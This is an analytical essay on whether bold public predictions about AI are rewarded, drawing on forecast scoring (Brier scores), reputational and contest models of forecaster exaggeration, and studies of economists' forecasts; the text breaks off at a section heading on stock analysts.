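# Do Bold AI Predictions Pay? Reputation, Selective Memory and the Scoring of Forecasters

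## What exactly is the claim, and how could it be tested?

Company executives, researchers, journalists, investors and professional forecasters all make public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). These predictions cover AI's abilities, such as when it will match a human expert at a given job, as well as money, employment and catastrophe. A bold call is a public forecast far from the consensus, meaning what most informed people expect at the time, in either direction. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a bold call by predicting advances in mathematics that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Ed Zitron, a writer known for scepticism about AI, made one in November 2024 by calling Meta "kind of a dying company" and saying its industry was pushing AI because it no longer knew how to grow.

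A forecast is a hit if it comes true as stated and a miss if it does not. Schmidt's forecast looks like a hit. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recounts that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Zitron's forecast looks like a miss. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu checked it against Meta's accounts and found that revenue grew 22% in 2024 and another 22% in 2025.

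Critics often say that people who make such calls cannot lose, because audiences remember the hits and forget the misses. The complaint is much older than AI. Francis Bacon, in *Essays of Francis Bacon*, put the credit that people give to prophecies down partly to the habit that "men mark when they hit, and never mark when they miss". The mathematician John Allen Paulos named this the Jeane Dixon effect, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Just how good are the odds-makers?* (2010), after the astrologer who became famous for a 1956 forecast that a Democrat would win the 1960 presidential election and die in office. The journalist Dan Gardner, in *2010: The Year in Failed Predictions*, gave the modern version: "Heads, I win. Tails, you forget we had a bet." Gardner's best case is the stock analyst Robert Prechter, whose 2010 forecast that the Dow Jones index would crash to 1,000 made news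 around the world. Very few reporters mentioned that Prechter had been forecasting much the same thing since 1987. (Gardner's article is, of course, a long list of misses that somebody did remember.)

### The four links

The complaint runs together four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Bold calls earn their makers more attention, money or standing than cautious forecasts do, counting the misses as well as the hits.
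2. Audiences remember hits better than misses.
3. Forecasters respond. Either they exaggerate, which means publishing a forecast further from the consensus than their real belief, or they say what they believe and the boldest of them get the microphone.
4. The public record of AI predictions therefore leans further from the consensus than the beliefs of informed people do.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits?* (2006) draws on two decades of scoring experts' political and economic forecasts. Experts who foresaw booms gave a 65% probability to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and experts who foresaw doom gave 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Tetlock reported that these experts were rarely penalized for being wrong, and that confident experts with one big idea made more mistakes but got more Google hits. Google hits measure attention,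 though, not income or the respect of colleagues. A proper test would start from a full list of forecasters, including obscure ones, and compare what the bold and the cautious went on to earn.

Bold predictions could also be rewarded even if people remembered the failed ones. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson argued that organisations often prefer overconfident managers, who promise more than they can deliver, push their teams harder when they fall behind, and deliver more overall. If investors treat the founders of AI companies the same way, founders benefit from announcing an aggressive launch date even when investors will remember every delay.

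Even if the public is not forgetful, people may remember hits better than misses because they hear about the hits more often. The economist Steven Levitt told the radio programme Freakonomics that a forecaster with a spectacular hit has every reason to keep bringing it up, while nobody gains much by repeating someone else's misses. Levitt's mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years, and talked a lot about those two predictions but not the other 13. Forecasters also misremember their own forecasts. According to Jason Collins's summary in *Expert Political judgment*, many experts in Tetlock's study claimed afterwards that they had given higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had. To test the claim about memory, a researcher has to collect forecasts when people make them, wait, and count how often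 anyone later mentions the hits and the misses. Starting from the predictions that people still talk about would leave out the forgotten ones.

The third claim has two versions, exaggeration and selection, which produce the same headlines. Exaggeration is a kind of dishonesty, which economists have modelled formally as a choice by forecasters who care about their reputations. Selection can happen even if everyone is sincere, because people hold a range of views and television producers call the ones at the extremes. Comparing what the same person says in public with what that person says in private or anonymously would distinguish the two. A gap would point to exaggeration. If there is no gap, but the people on television hold more extreme views than their peers, selection explains the headlines.

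For AI, the last claim has had some study. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects AI forecasts, expected people to publicise early dates for human-level AI more often than late ones. One of its reasons was that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not share. For example, the phrase "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than its denial. The group put the resulting difference between public statements and surveys at less than a decade for median predictions. That skew is limited, and the mechanism involves neither reward nor memory, so a public record that favours bold predictions would not by itself show that they are rewarded. The estimate also predates the current AI boom and covers enthusiasts better than sceptics, though someone who expects AI to collapse next year is also stating a belief that others do not share.

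### When a bold call pays

A little arithmetic shows how much weight the claim about memory has to bear. The formula here is an illustration and comes from no published model. Let *p* be the true chance that a bold call comes true, *G* the gain to the forecaster if it does, *L* the cost of a miss that people remember, and *r* the share of misses that they remember. Making the call pays, on average, when

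*pG* > (1 − *p*)*rL*

Suppose a prediction has a 10% chance of coming true. If people remember every miss, the gain from a hit must exceed nine times the loss from a miss (0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9) for the prediction to benefit the forecaster on average. If they remember one miss in five, the gain need only exceed 1.8 times the loss. At Gardner's extreme, where nobody remembers any miss, *r* is zero and any gain is enough. Levitt's mother, with two hits in 15 tries, would have needed a gain of 6.5 times the loss under perfect memory and 1.3 times with one miss in five remembered.

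The formula sets the payoff to a cautious forecast at zero, though caution may bring a steady income. It leaves out the attention a bold forecast gets before anyone knows the outcome, which may be most of the reward. It also holds *r* fixed, but one big hit might make people forget a dozen earlier misses, as seems to have happened with Jeane Dixon.

A high *p* can make a bold call worthwhile, just as a low *r* can. If a call has a 60% chance of coming true and the consensus is mistaken, the call is worth making even under perfect memory, as long as the gain from being right exceeds two-thirds of the loss from being wrong. So the success of some people who made bold AI calls is not evidence of selective memory until someone estimates how good the calls were.

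### Telling skill from luck

Estimating that takes a track record, meaning all of a forecaster's checkable predictions and their outcomes. For example, the team behind the annual State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Its list of strongest calls includes the collapse of the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Arm and the rapid rise of open reasoning models, and anyone reading only that list would think the team remarkable. The full record, for forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were full hits. That may well be a good record, because 48% is impressive if the predictions were surprising, though poor if they were safe. Counting hits can't settle which it is, because the count doesn't include how likely each event was or how sure the forecaster claimed to be.

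Stating predictions as probabilities solves part of this. "Being right or wrong is a matter of degree," Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in an interview about *Expert Political Judgment*. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Tetlock's boom and doom forecasters were badly calibrated. But calibration is only part of accuracy. Collins notes that a fence-sitter can be perfectly calibrated without separating the events that will happen from those that will not.

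The Brier score rewards both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose an event, such as a crash in AI shares, happens once in ten years. Every January, one forecaster gives it an 80% chance of happening that year and another gives it 10%.

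| | Says 80% every year | Says 10% every year |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine years without a crash | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| The year of the crash | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Average over ten years | 0.58 | 0.09 |

Overall, the 80% forecaster's score is more than six times worse than the other forecaster's, and worse than that of someone who said 50% every year. In the year of the crash, though, the 80% forecaster scores 0.04 against the other's 0.81 (lower is better), and can truthfully say "I called it" from then on. An audience that remembers only that year will rank the two in the wrong order.

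A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones gets a better Brier score by making bold forecasts than by hedging. Glenn Brier, who devised the score at the US Weather Bureau, worked through an example in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), with ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. On today's scale, which halves Brier's original numbers, the forecaster in the example scored about 0.10, where lower is better. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Brier warned only that a forecaster who puts down nothing but zeros and ones without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself".

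In the crash example, someone who said 0% every January would score 0.10, almost the same as the 10% forecaster, despite having ruled out something that happened. Other scoring rules penalise that mistake much more heavily. Ten years with one event is also a tiny sample, and a single dramatic hit is weaker evidence of skill than it feels. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly calling an extreme event can even be a sign of poor forecasting ability, because people who often make extreme forecasts are the most likely to get one right.

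The cleanest data come from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities on the same dated questions and the organisers score them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes one that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on matters from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Because everyone answers the same questions, nobody can look good by choosing easy ones. The organisers also set the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, in advance, so forecasters get no credit for events that almost happened or might still happen later. AI systems have since joined these tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting bots in that summer's round, but by a margin too small to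 distinguish from chance.

Most bold predictions about AI are made outside forecasting tournaments, with no probability and often no date. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. Zitron's description of Meta as "dying" is similarly vague. Luu concedes that one could argue Meta is dying but has not died yet, though this would not be in the spirit of what Zitron said. Anyone scoring public figures has to make such judgements, and a hostile scorer will make them differently from a friendly one.

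### Three rival accounts

Perhaps people do remember misses, and punish them. Old predictions stay online, where a public forecaster's enemies can search for them. Rivals gain from digging up old errors, although Levitt thought nobody did. People were quoting Marcus's "pure fantasy" again in the autumn of 2026, after the mathematics results came in. If this account is right, forecasters should lose readers, invitations or funding after a conspicuous miss, relative to similar people whose predictions came true. Finding lists of old misses would not be enough evidence, since a list can circulate among critics without the forecaster losing any admirers. Luu says that Zitron's fans claim his predictions were true, which is worse than forgetting them and harder to correct.

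Caution may also be rewarded more than boldness. In the same Freakonomics conversation, Levitt said that pension fund managers want to be "completely within the pack", because nobody can blame them much for an error that everyone made. This gives them a reason to shade, or publish a forecast closer to the consensus than their real belief. Tetlock had to promise the experts in the political study anonymity before these "wary professionals" would take part, which suggests some of them thought a bad score would hurt them. Shading would make public forecasts bunch together more tightly than the same people's private ones, while exaggeration would spread them further apart. Both could happen at once, with salaried experts shading while founders and newsletter writers exaggerate, in which case an average over all forecasters would hide both.

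The remaining possibility is that people who made bold AI forecasts were rewarded because they were right. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, made some of the slowest forecasts. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Company leaders, who are often suspected of hype, were slightly too optimistic. Many forecasts that sounded wild were good bets against a consensus that far off, and it made sense to pay attention to the people who made them.

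Some consensus forecasts were closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI system scored 40.7%. The median forecast for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. Whether a prediction counts as bold, and whether bold predictions beat the consensus, therefore depends on which group's forecasts represent informed opinion.

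Forecasters can also look accurate because they always predict the same thing. Eighteen months in which AI outran most expectations will make everyone who predicts fast progress look good, including people who would have said "faster than you think" in any year since 1960. The accuracy account holds only if bold forecasters beat the consensus over their whole track records, in slow periods as well as fast ones, on questions they did not pick themselves. Rewards must also follow accuracy, so that among equally bold forecasters, those with better scores end up with larger audiences.

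## Does a forecaster who wants a good reputation gain by being bold?

The inequality *pG* > (1 − *p*)*rL* takes the gain from a hit and the loss from a miss as given. Economists have tried to derive both from the behaviour of an audience that wants to work out which forecasters are well informed. In most of these models, the audience is sharper than a real one. It remembers every forecast, checks it against the outcome and updates its opinion of the forecaster by the rules of probability, yet some forecasters still exaggerate.

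### The honest forecast

In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen built two models with the same starting assumptions. Everyone begins with the same public belief, called the common prior, about an unknown number. For example, the number could be the year in which AI reaches a stated level of ability, and the public belief could centre on 2050, the consensus. Each forecaster also has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else has, such as unpublished results or a better way of reading the published ones. The signal equals the truth plus a random error.

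An honest forecaster publishes a weighted average of the two. The weights depend on precision, which is one divided by the variance, so a belief with a wide margin of error has low precision. With *t* for the precision of the signal and *n* for the precision of the prior:

honest forecast = *t*/(*t* + *n*) × signal + *n*/(*t* + *n*) × consensus

Suppose the consensus forecast is 2050 and a forecaster's own signal, which is exactly as precise, points to 2030. The honest forecast gives each a weight of one half and is therefore 2040, which is already fairly bold. A forecast earlier than 2040 would exaggerate the signal, and one between 2040 and 2050 would shade it toward the consensus.

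### Why a judge makes forecasters cautious

In the reputation model, forecasters want to be thought well informed because that brings better pay and better jobs. The audience sees the forecast and, later, the outcome. It infers the forecaster's private signal from the forecast and judges how close that signal was to the outcome, because talented forecasters have more accurate signals. It doesn't just check how close the forecast was, since anybody can get reasonably close by copying the consensus.

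Now suppose the audience believes that forecasters are honest. If the forecaster publishes 2040, people will deduce a signal of 2030. But the forecaster expects the true date to be about 2040, so expects that signal to look ten years too early. The forecaster would rather be credited with a signal of 2040, and so publishes 2045, which is what an honest forecaster with that signal would publish. In general, the weight on the signal is squared. Here it falls from ½ to ¼, so the forecast is 5 years from the consensus instead of 10.

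This works only on a credulous audience. Once people catch on, they read 2045 differently, which gives the forecaster a new reason to adjust, and Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that this process can never settle on forecasts that fully reveal the signal. Forecasters can still convey a much cruder message, that the date is sooner or later than the consensus. If the consensus and the signal each have a standard deviation of ten years, "sooner" gives the audience a best guess of about 2044, whether the signal pointed to 2030 or to 2049. Forecasters no longer shade these forecasts, but most of the information is lost. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that *The Economist* once found surprisingly good economic forecasts among London dustmen, who presumably had no reputation as economists to protect.

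An expert who cares about reputation in this sense loses by being bold, even when the evidence supports it.

### Why a contest makes them exaggerate

Many forecasters are ranked against each other instead of being judged individually. *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, used to survey economic forecasters twice a year and typically wrote about whoever had been most accurate over the previous six months. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model, a very large number of forecasters publish at the same time, and whoever is closest to the outcome wins a prize, which is shared if there is a tie. The expected reward from publishing a given date is the chance that the date is right, divided by the number of rivals who would also be right.

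Rivals cluster around 2050, because they all give the consensus some weight. Starting from the honest 2040, our forecaster can move a little earlier at almost no cost, since the chance of being right is flat near its peak. The crowd starts thinning immediately. If everyone else were honest, the best reply in this example would be to ignore the consensus altogether and publish the raw signal, 2030. But the rivals are making the same calculation, they spread out too, and the pull weakens. The contest settles where everyone gives the signal the weight

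*C* = (√(*t*² + 4*nt*) − *t*) / 2*n*

If the precisions are equal, *C* is about 0.62 and the published date is about 2037.6. With ten-year standard deviations again, moving from 2040 to 2037.6 lowers the forecaster's chance of naming the right date by about 5% but lowers the number of rivals sharing the prize by about 10%, so the forecaster gains by moving.

How much forecasters distort their forecasts depends on how firm the consensus is. In the table, the signal stays at 2030 and the consensus at 2050, and only their relative precision changes.

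| Precision of the consensus | Honest | Shaded for a trusting judge | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the signal's | 2034 | 2037.2 | 2033.4 |
| Equal to the signal's | 2040 | 2045 | 2037.6 |
| Four times the signal's | 2046 | 2049.2 | 2042.2 |

In the bottom row, the contest forecast is nearly twice as far from the consensus as the honest one (7.8 years against 4). Forecasters with the least private information exaggerate the most relative to what they believe. If nobody had any private information, an honest forecaster would repeat the consensus date of 2050, while contestants would spread their guesses over the whole range of dates that the public thinks possible. A wide spread of confident and contradictory AI dates could therefore come from people who all know the same things.

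Forecasters exaggerate equally in both directions. In the equal-precision case, a sceptic whose signal points to 2070 expects 2060 but publishes 2062.4. A contest therefore widens the range of public forecasts at both ends without moving the average, so it can't by itself explain a public record that leans towards early dates.

In a contest, boldness can pay even if the audience remembers every miss. A contest sets *L* in the inequality to zero, because everyone who fails to win gets nothing, whether they missed by one year or by thirty. It does require an audience that rewards rank and ignores the size of errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that audiences do this because their attention is limited, and it is easier to remember who came first than how far off everyone was. This explanation resembles the complaint about selective memory, but a newspaper that announced its prize rules in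 advance would have the same effect on forecasters even if its readers remembered every number.

When all contestants exaggerate equally, nobody gets ahead on average, but an honest contestant would fall behind. A reader who knew the rules and the precisions could undo the distortion by working back from 2037.6 to the signal of 2030, then forward to the honest forecast of 2040.

Real forecasters presumably care about both their reputation and winning contests. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two motives in one model. Forecasters exaggerate when the contest matters more and shade toward the consensus when reputation matters more. At exactly one mixture of the motives, these distortions cancel and everyone tells the truth. If reputation matters too much, precise forecasts stop being credible, as in the pure reputation model. So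 public forecasts that look honest are weak evidence that forecasters have no incentive to distort them.

### Forecasters who know how good they are

The argument for caution assumes that forecasters know no more about their own talent than the audience does. That seems doubtful for anyone with a few years' experience, and forecasters who do know more can gain reputation by being bold.

Three experts each have a signal of 2030, while the consensus forecast is 2050. If their signals are four times as precise as the consensus, equally precise, and a quarter as precise, their honest forecasts are 2034, 2040 and 2046 respectively. An audience that understands that better evidence moves an honest expert further from the consensus will treat that distance as a sign of quality, which tempts the weaker experts to publish earlier dates than they believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational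 cheap talk*, proved that if the audience takes each published date as an honest best guess, experts who know their own ability want to exaggerate it.

Whether boldness helps a forecaster's reputation depends on how firm the consensus is. Marinovic and colleagues explain that when the public has little idea of the answer, distance from the consensus is weak evidence of good information, so forecasters tend to be cautious. When the consensus is firm, only someone with excellent information would honestly stray far from it, so straying impresses people.

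Economists disagree about how boldness changes over a career. One view is that young forecasters, who don't yet know how good they are, should be cautious, and established ones bold. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole reached the opposite conclusion for managers who make repeated decisions about the same unchanging situation: they are bold when young and cautious when older. In their model, managers know how good their information is, and the market judges them only on their decisions, without seeing the results.

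### Following whoever spoke first

So far everyone has published at the same moment, but in practice people hear each other's forecasts, which gives them another reason to suppress what they know. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. In their model, two managers decide one after the other, and neither knows whether they themselves are smart or dumb. Smart managers tend to receive similar signals because their signals reflect the same truth, while dumb managers receive noise. If the second manager contradicts the first, people suspect that at least one of them is dumb. If both make the same mistake, people can attribute it to a shock that misled smart managers too.

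Scharfstein and Stein thought this similarity between smart managers' signals was essential for herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that it was needed only in a special case, which Scharfstein and Stein's model assumed. In other cases, ordinary probability is enough to produce herding. Suppose researchers must say publicly, one after another, whether a new AI method will work. Informed people give it a 45% chance, and each researcher has private evidence that is right 70% of the time.

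1. The first has favourable evidence. The chance rises to 66%, and this researcher says that the method will work.
2. The second also has favourable evidence, which raises the chance to 82%, and agrees.
3. The third has unfavourable evidence. That brings the chance back down to 66%, which still makes success more likely than not. A researcher who wants to look well informed will therefore say that it will work.

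The third researcher would have made the same statement whatever the evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from it. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. A group that initially leaned against the method now endorses it unanimously, based on two people's evidence. Each follower is being timid, but herding can still move the group far from its original consensus. An outsider who counted endorsements would badly overestimate how much evidence was behind them.

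A strong reputation seems to make forecasters less likely to follow the crowd. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, argues that people with strong reputations trust their own signals more and can better withstand a bad outcome.

### Experts, quacks and the price of speaking

Unlike these models, *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) lets analysts choose whether and when to make a prediction. The analysts are either experts, who may discover the answer at some point, or quacks, who never learn anything. Each analyst knows which type they are, but the audience does not.

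The simplest example has two periods, say two years. A question has two equally likely answers, and the truth comes out at the end of the second year. The analyst is equally likely to be an expert or a quack. An expert has some chance of learning the answer in the first year and, failing that, another chance in the second. The analyst may make one prediction, in either year, or say nothing. After each year, the analyst earns a reward that grows with the audience's belief that the analyst is an expert.

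Suppose experts speak as soon as they know and never guess. Then experts stay silent when they know nothing, which sometimes happens. If quacks never made early predictions, an early prediction would prove expertise, and every quack would make one. The same goes for late predictions and for silence. So quacks must do each of these some of the time, which can only last if all three are, on average, equally good for a quack's reputation.

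An expert who already knows the answer must prefer to say so now, so an early correct prediction has to earn a better reputation than a late one. But quacks would then all rush to predict early, unless doing so hurt their reputation in the meantime. It does, because people think less of an analyst who has just made a prediction than of one who has kept quiet.

Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of learning the answer each year, and the reward rises with the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert, a payoff Smirnov and Starkov use in one of their examples. The audience starts by giving every analyst a 50% chance of being an expert. Solving Smirnov and Starkov's equations gives these probabilities that the audience assigns to the analyst being an expert.

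| | End of year 1 | Outcome known, prediction right | Outcome known, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts in year 1 | 49% | 66% | 0% |
| Predicts in year 2 | 51% | 64% | 0% |
| Says nothing | 51% | 56% | 56% |

The early dip in reputation is small here, but the reason for it is general. In the first year, 52% of quacks make a prediction and 50% of experts do, so making one is slight evidence that the forecaster is a quack. In the second year, 59% of the quacks who have kept quiet make one, still against 50% of experts, so late predictions deserve even less trust.

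The last column reverses the usual complaint about forecasters, because here the audience remembers every miss. A single miss exposes a quack for good, since real experts in this model are never wrong. Quacks make predictions anyway. On the figures above, a quack who guesses in the first year ends up with a reputation of either 66% or zero, an average of 33%, when staying silent would have guaranteed 56%. The gamble is worth it only because forecasters with the highest reputations earn disproportionately more.

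Smirnov and Starkov show that predictions can stay spread over several dates only if the final reward rises at least in proportion to the odds that the analyst is an expert. Someone whom people think 99% likely to be an expert has odds of 99 to 1, and someone at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the first would have to earn about eleven times as much as the second. This condition is demanding but not absurd in a market with superstars. If each improvement in the odds is worth less than the one before, analysts have to speak on a single agreed date or not at all, and making a prediction can then raise a reputation immediately.

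In the model, a quack gains exactly as much on average from a bold prediction as from a safe one or from silence. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance and the other 30%. A quack must find the two guesses equally attractive, or all quacks would make the same one. Among predictions made just before the outcome, a correct call of the unlikely answer must therefore earn 7/3 as much as a correct call of the likely one. Journalists would notice the larger reward and conclude that quacks gain by being bold, but it only makes up for the lower chance of being right. Forecasters who know something do better than quacks. In the two-year example, an expert who learns the answer in the first year and says so earns about 1.7 times what a quack can expect.

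### How well do these models fit AI commentary?

Some of these models' assumptions look reasonable. AI commentators share much public information, such as benchmark results and surveys of researchers, and some, especially those inside the laboratories, also have private evidence. A few famous names plausibly get most of the attention, as the contest and the quack's gamble both require. Field studies of economists and stock analysts give some evidence that forecasters exaggerate, but those people forecast things like next year's growth, which everybody can soon look up.

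A forecaster may retire before the outcome of a timeline forecast for 2050 is known. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if nobody could ever see the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation and did not know their own talent would repeat the consensus. In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers who know how good their information is exaggerate in the same situation. So a long delay could make AI forecasters more timid or more extreme, depending on how well they know their own abilities. It also weakens the quack's gamble, since a prize that arrives in 2050 is not worth much today.

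Vague claims cause a different problem, because a contest needs a number that can be closer to the outcome than somebody else's. Zitron's description of Meta as "dying" doesn't provide one. A quack who says that AI will soon "change everything" avoids the zero in the last column of the table and can still claim credit if something big happens. The models leave out this option, which real quacks would probably choose.

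AI commentators also lack an agreed evaluator. Each has an audience, and the audiences disagree even about what has happened. This matters for the contest, where forecasters have an incentive to move away from wherever their rivals cluster. A writer seeking sceptical readers competes mainly with other sceptics, and might need to predict a crash next year if the rest predict one eventually. An enthusiast competing with other enthusiasts might likewise need to be more optimistic than the rest.

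A common prior is also hard to find among AI forecasters. Someone who predicts 2030 may sincerely think that people who predict 2050 have the wrong model of AI progress. Marinovic and colleagues concede that their method will overstate exaggeration if forecasters start from different beliefs. Measuring exaggeration in AI forecasts by their distance from the consensus would have the same problem.

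The reward for silence that Smirnov and Starkov describe fits a professor who is already respected. A newsletter writer has to make claims to get readers, and for someone unknown, the attention could easily outweigh a small loss of credibility. Smirnov and Starkov acknowledge that analysts also benefit from being seen, and cite evidence that media exposure helps their careers even after accounting for accuracy.

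Of these models, only an extension by Marinovic and colleagues includes people who profit from what others do in response to a forecast. In that extension, forecasters skew their forecasts in whichever direction the market rewards, and the best-informed forecasters skew theirs the most. The chief executive of an AI company, who needs investors and recruits, fits the extension much better than the contest. Executives can also help make their own forecasts come true, which the basic models rule out.

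A forecast can affect whether anyone can check it, as well as the outcome. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, by the economist Fanny Camara, studies experts whose advice determines how much the public later finds out. If an adviser says a project will fail, people may not try it, and then nobody learns whether the adviser was right. Similarly, if governments paused AI development because of warnings of catastrophe, and no catastrophe followed, it would be hard to tell whether the pause had prevented one.

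*An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) describes experts with no ability who keep a good reputation indefinitely, even though their audience is rational and has unlimited data on their past predictions. Their reputation attracts clients, the clients bring inside information, and the experts use it to make good predictions. A commentator famous for AI forecasts could benefit in the same way if people inside the AI laboratories like to talk to them.

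Finally, real audiences are not as clever as the ones in the models. *Looking into crystal balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the reputation game in a laboratory, where some people were reporters with private information and others were evaluators. Reporters often misreported, even when honesty could have been a stable strategy. They were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but the evaluators had trouble working out what the reporters were doing. Evaluators also gave accuracy the most weight when reporters were most likely to misreport, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Ottaviani concluded that firms should trust experts more when the outcome is more uncertain. That is mildly encouraging for AI timelines, though the laboratory evaluators at least saw the outcome before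 they had to judge.

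## Do economists and stock analysts profit from bold forecasts?

Finance is the closest thing to a natural test of these models. Economists and stock analysts forecast numbers with dates attached, such as next year's growth or a company's earnings per share, so researchers can check them without arguing over the meaning of a word like "dying". They publish every few months, often under their own names, and researchers can see who later moves to a better firm and who loses their job. Some still make forecasts that are hard to prove wrong. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) mentions the "40 Per Cent Rule", which the economist Nouriel Roubini applied to the chance of a second US recession. A forecaster who says 40% can claim foresight if the recession comes and say it was always unlikely if it doesn't.

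### Economists who need publicity

The average of many economic forecasts is publicly available and beats nearly every individual forecaster. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) argue that forecasters still publish different numbers because employers pay them for publicity as well as accuracy. A car manufacturer wants an economist who helps it plan, while an independent consultant wants to be in the newspaper as the person who got it right.

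In their model nobody has private information, and all forecasters know the true odds of every outcome. The expected wage from publishing a forecast *x* is

base pay − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* × *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the expected outcome, *f*(*x*) is the chance that *x* happens and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters who publish it. *P* is the value of the publicity for a correct forecast, and *s* and *b* are the weights that the employer puts on accuracy and publicity. If *b* is zero, everyone publishes *μ*. If *s* is zero, forecasters spread out so that 5% of them publish an outcome that has a 5% chance of happening. When employers differ, the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity make the most extreme forecasts, because the others would lose more pay for inaccuracy than they could expect to gain from publicity.

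Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of US growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995, collected in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent forecasters differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for economists at industrial corporations. Banks, econometric modelling firms and securities firms fell in between. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus.

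The independents' bold forecasts also had the largest errors. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records. Four firms beat it in the first decade, but none of them did so in the second.

The type of employer explained almost none of the direction in which forecasters strayed. This does not rule out what the three economists call the Rolodex hypothesis, that journalists keep the phone numbers of a perennial bull and a perennial bear, who get publicity whether or not they are ever right. Perennial bulls and bears in the same industry would cancel out in an industry average.

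The study also measured boldness among people who presumably gain from publicity, but it did not measure that gain, for which the evidence is anecdotal. *Business Week* ran an article and photograph of the economist who had come closest the year before, and *Blue Chip* held an annual dinner for its winner. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced *Blue Chip*'s top forecast. Reporters had good reason not to name the worst forecasters, who took part without pay and could stop. This kept the penalty for a miss close to zero, as the contest model assumes.

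Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found a similar pattern among the named economists in *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey from 1982 to 2002. Economists whose firms carried their own names strayed further from the average than the others, by 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points on interest rates. These economists have the most to gain from publicity, but they may also just be bolder people, who are more likely to start a firm. To separate the two explanations, Mitchell and Pearce allowed each economist a personal level of boldness, and the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant. Few economists in the sample changed industry, so the test was weak, but selection could still explain the whole pattern.

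### Does boldness grow with experience?

Theorists disagreed about whether forecasters should become bolder or more timid over a career, and the evidence is also mixed. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters grew more radical and less accurate as they became older and more established. The sample covered 118 economists and 15 models from *Business Week*'s annual survey between 1971 and 1992. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, every ten years of extra experience moved forecasts of economic growth another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, when growth is often only 2 or 3%.

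A 1997 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's analysis on the bank's own survey and contradicted the earlier result. The paper attributes the conflict to a difference in method between the surveys. The likely difference is anonymity, since *Business Week* printed forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia survey identifies them only by code numbers. If that is the reason, economists became bolder with age only when readers could identify them, as one would expect if they were doing it for their reputations.

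The economists named in *The Wall Street Journal* showed the opposite pattern. Mitchell and Pearce found that someone with ten years in the survey was about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average interest rate forecast than a newcomer. Economists who had been wildly wrong may have dropped out to avoid embarrassment, which would make the veterans look more cautious than they were. The effect of age is small and changes sign from one survey to the next. The finding that independent forecasters are bolder is much safer, because it appears in all three surveys that printed names or employers.

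### Stock analysts with a job to lose

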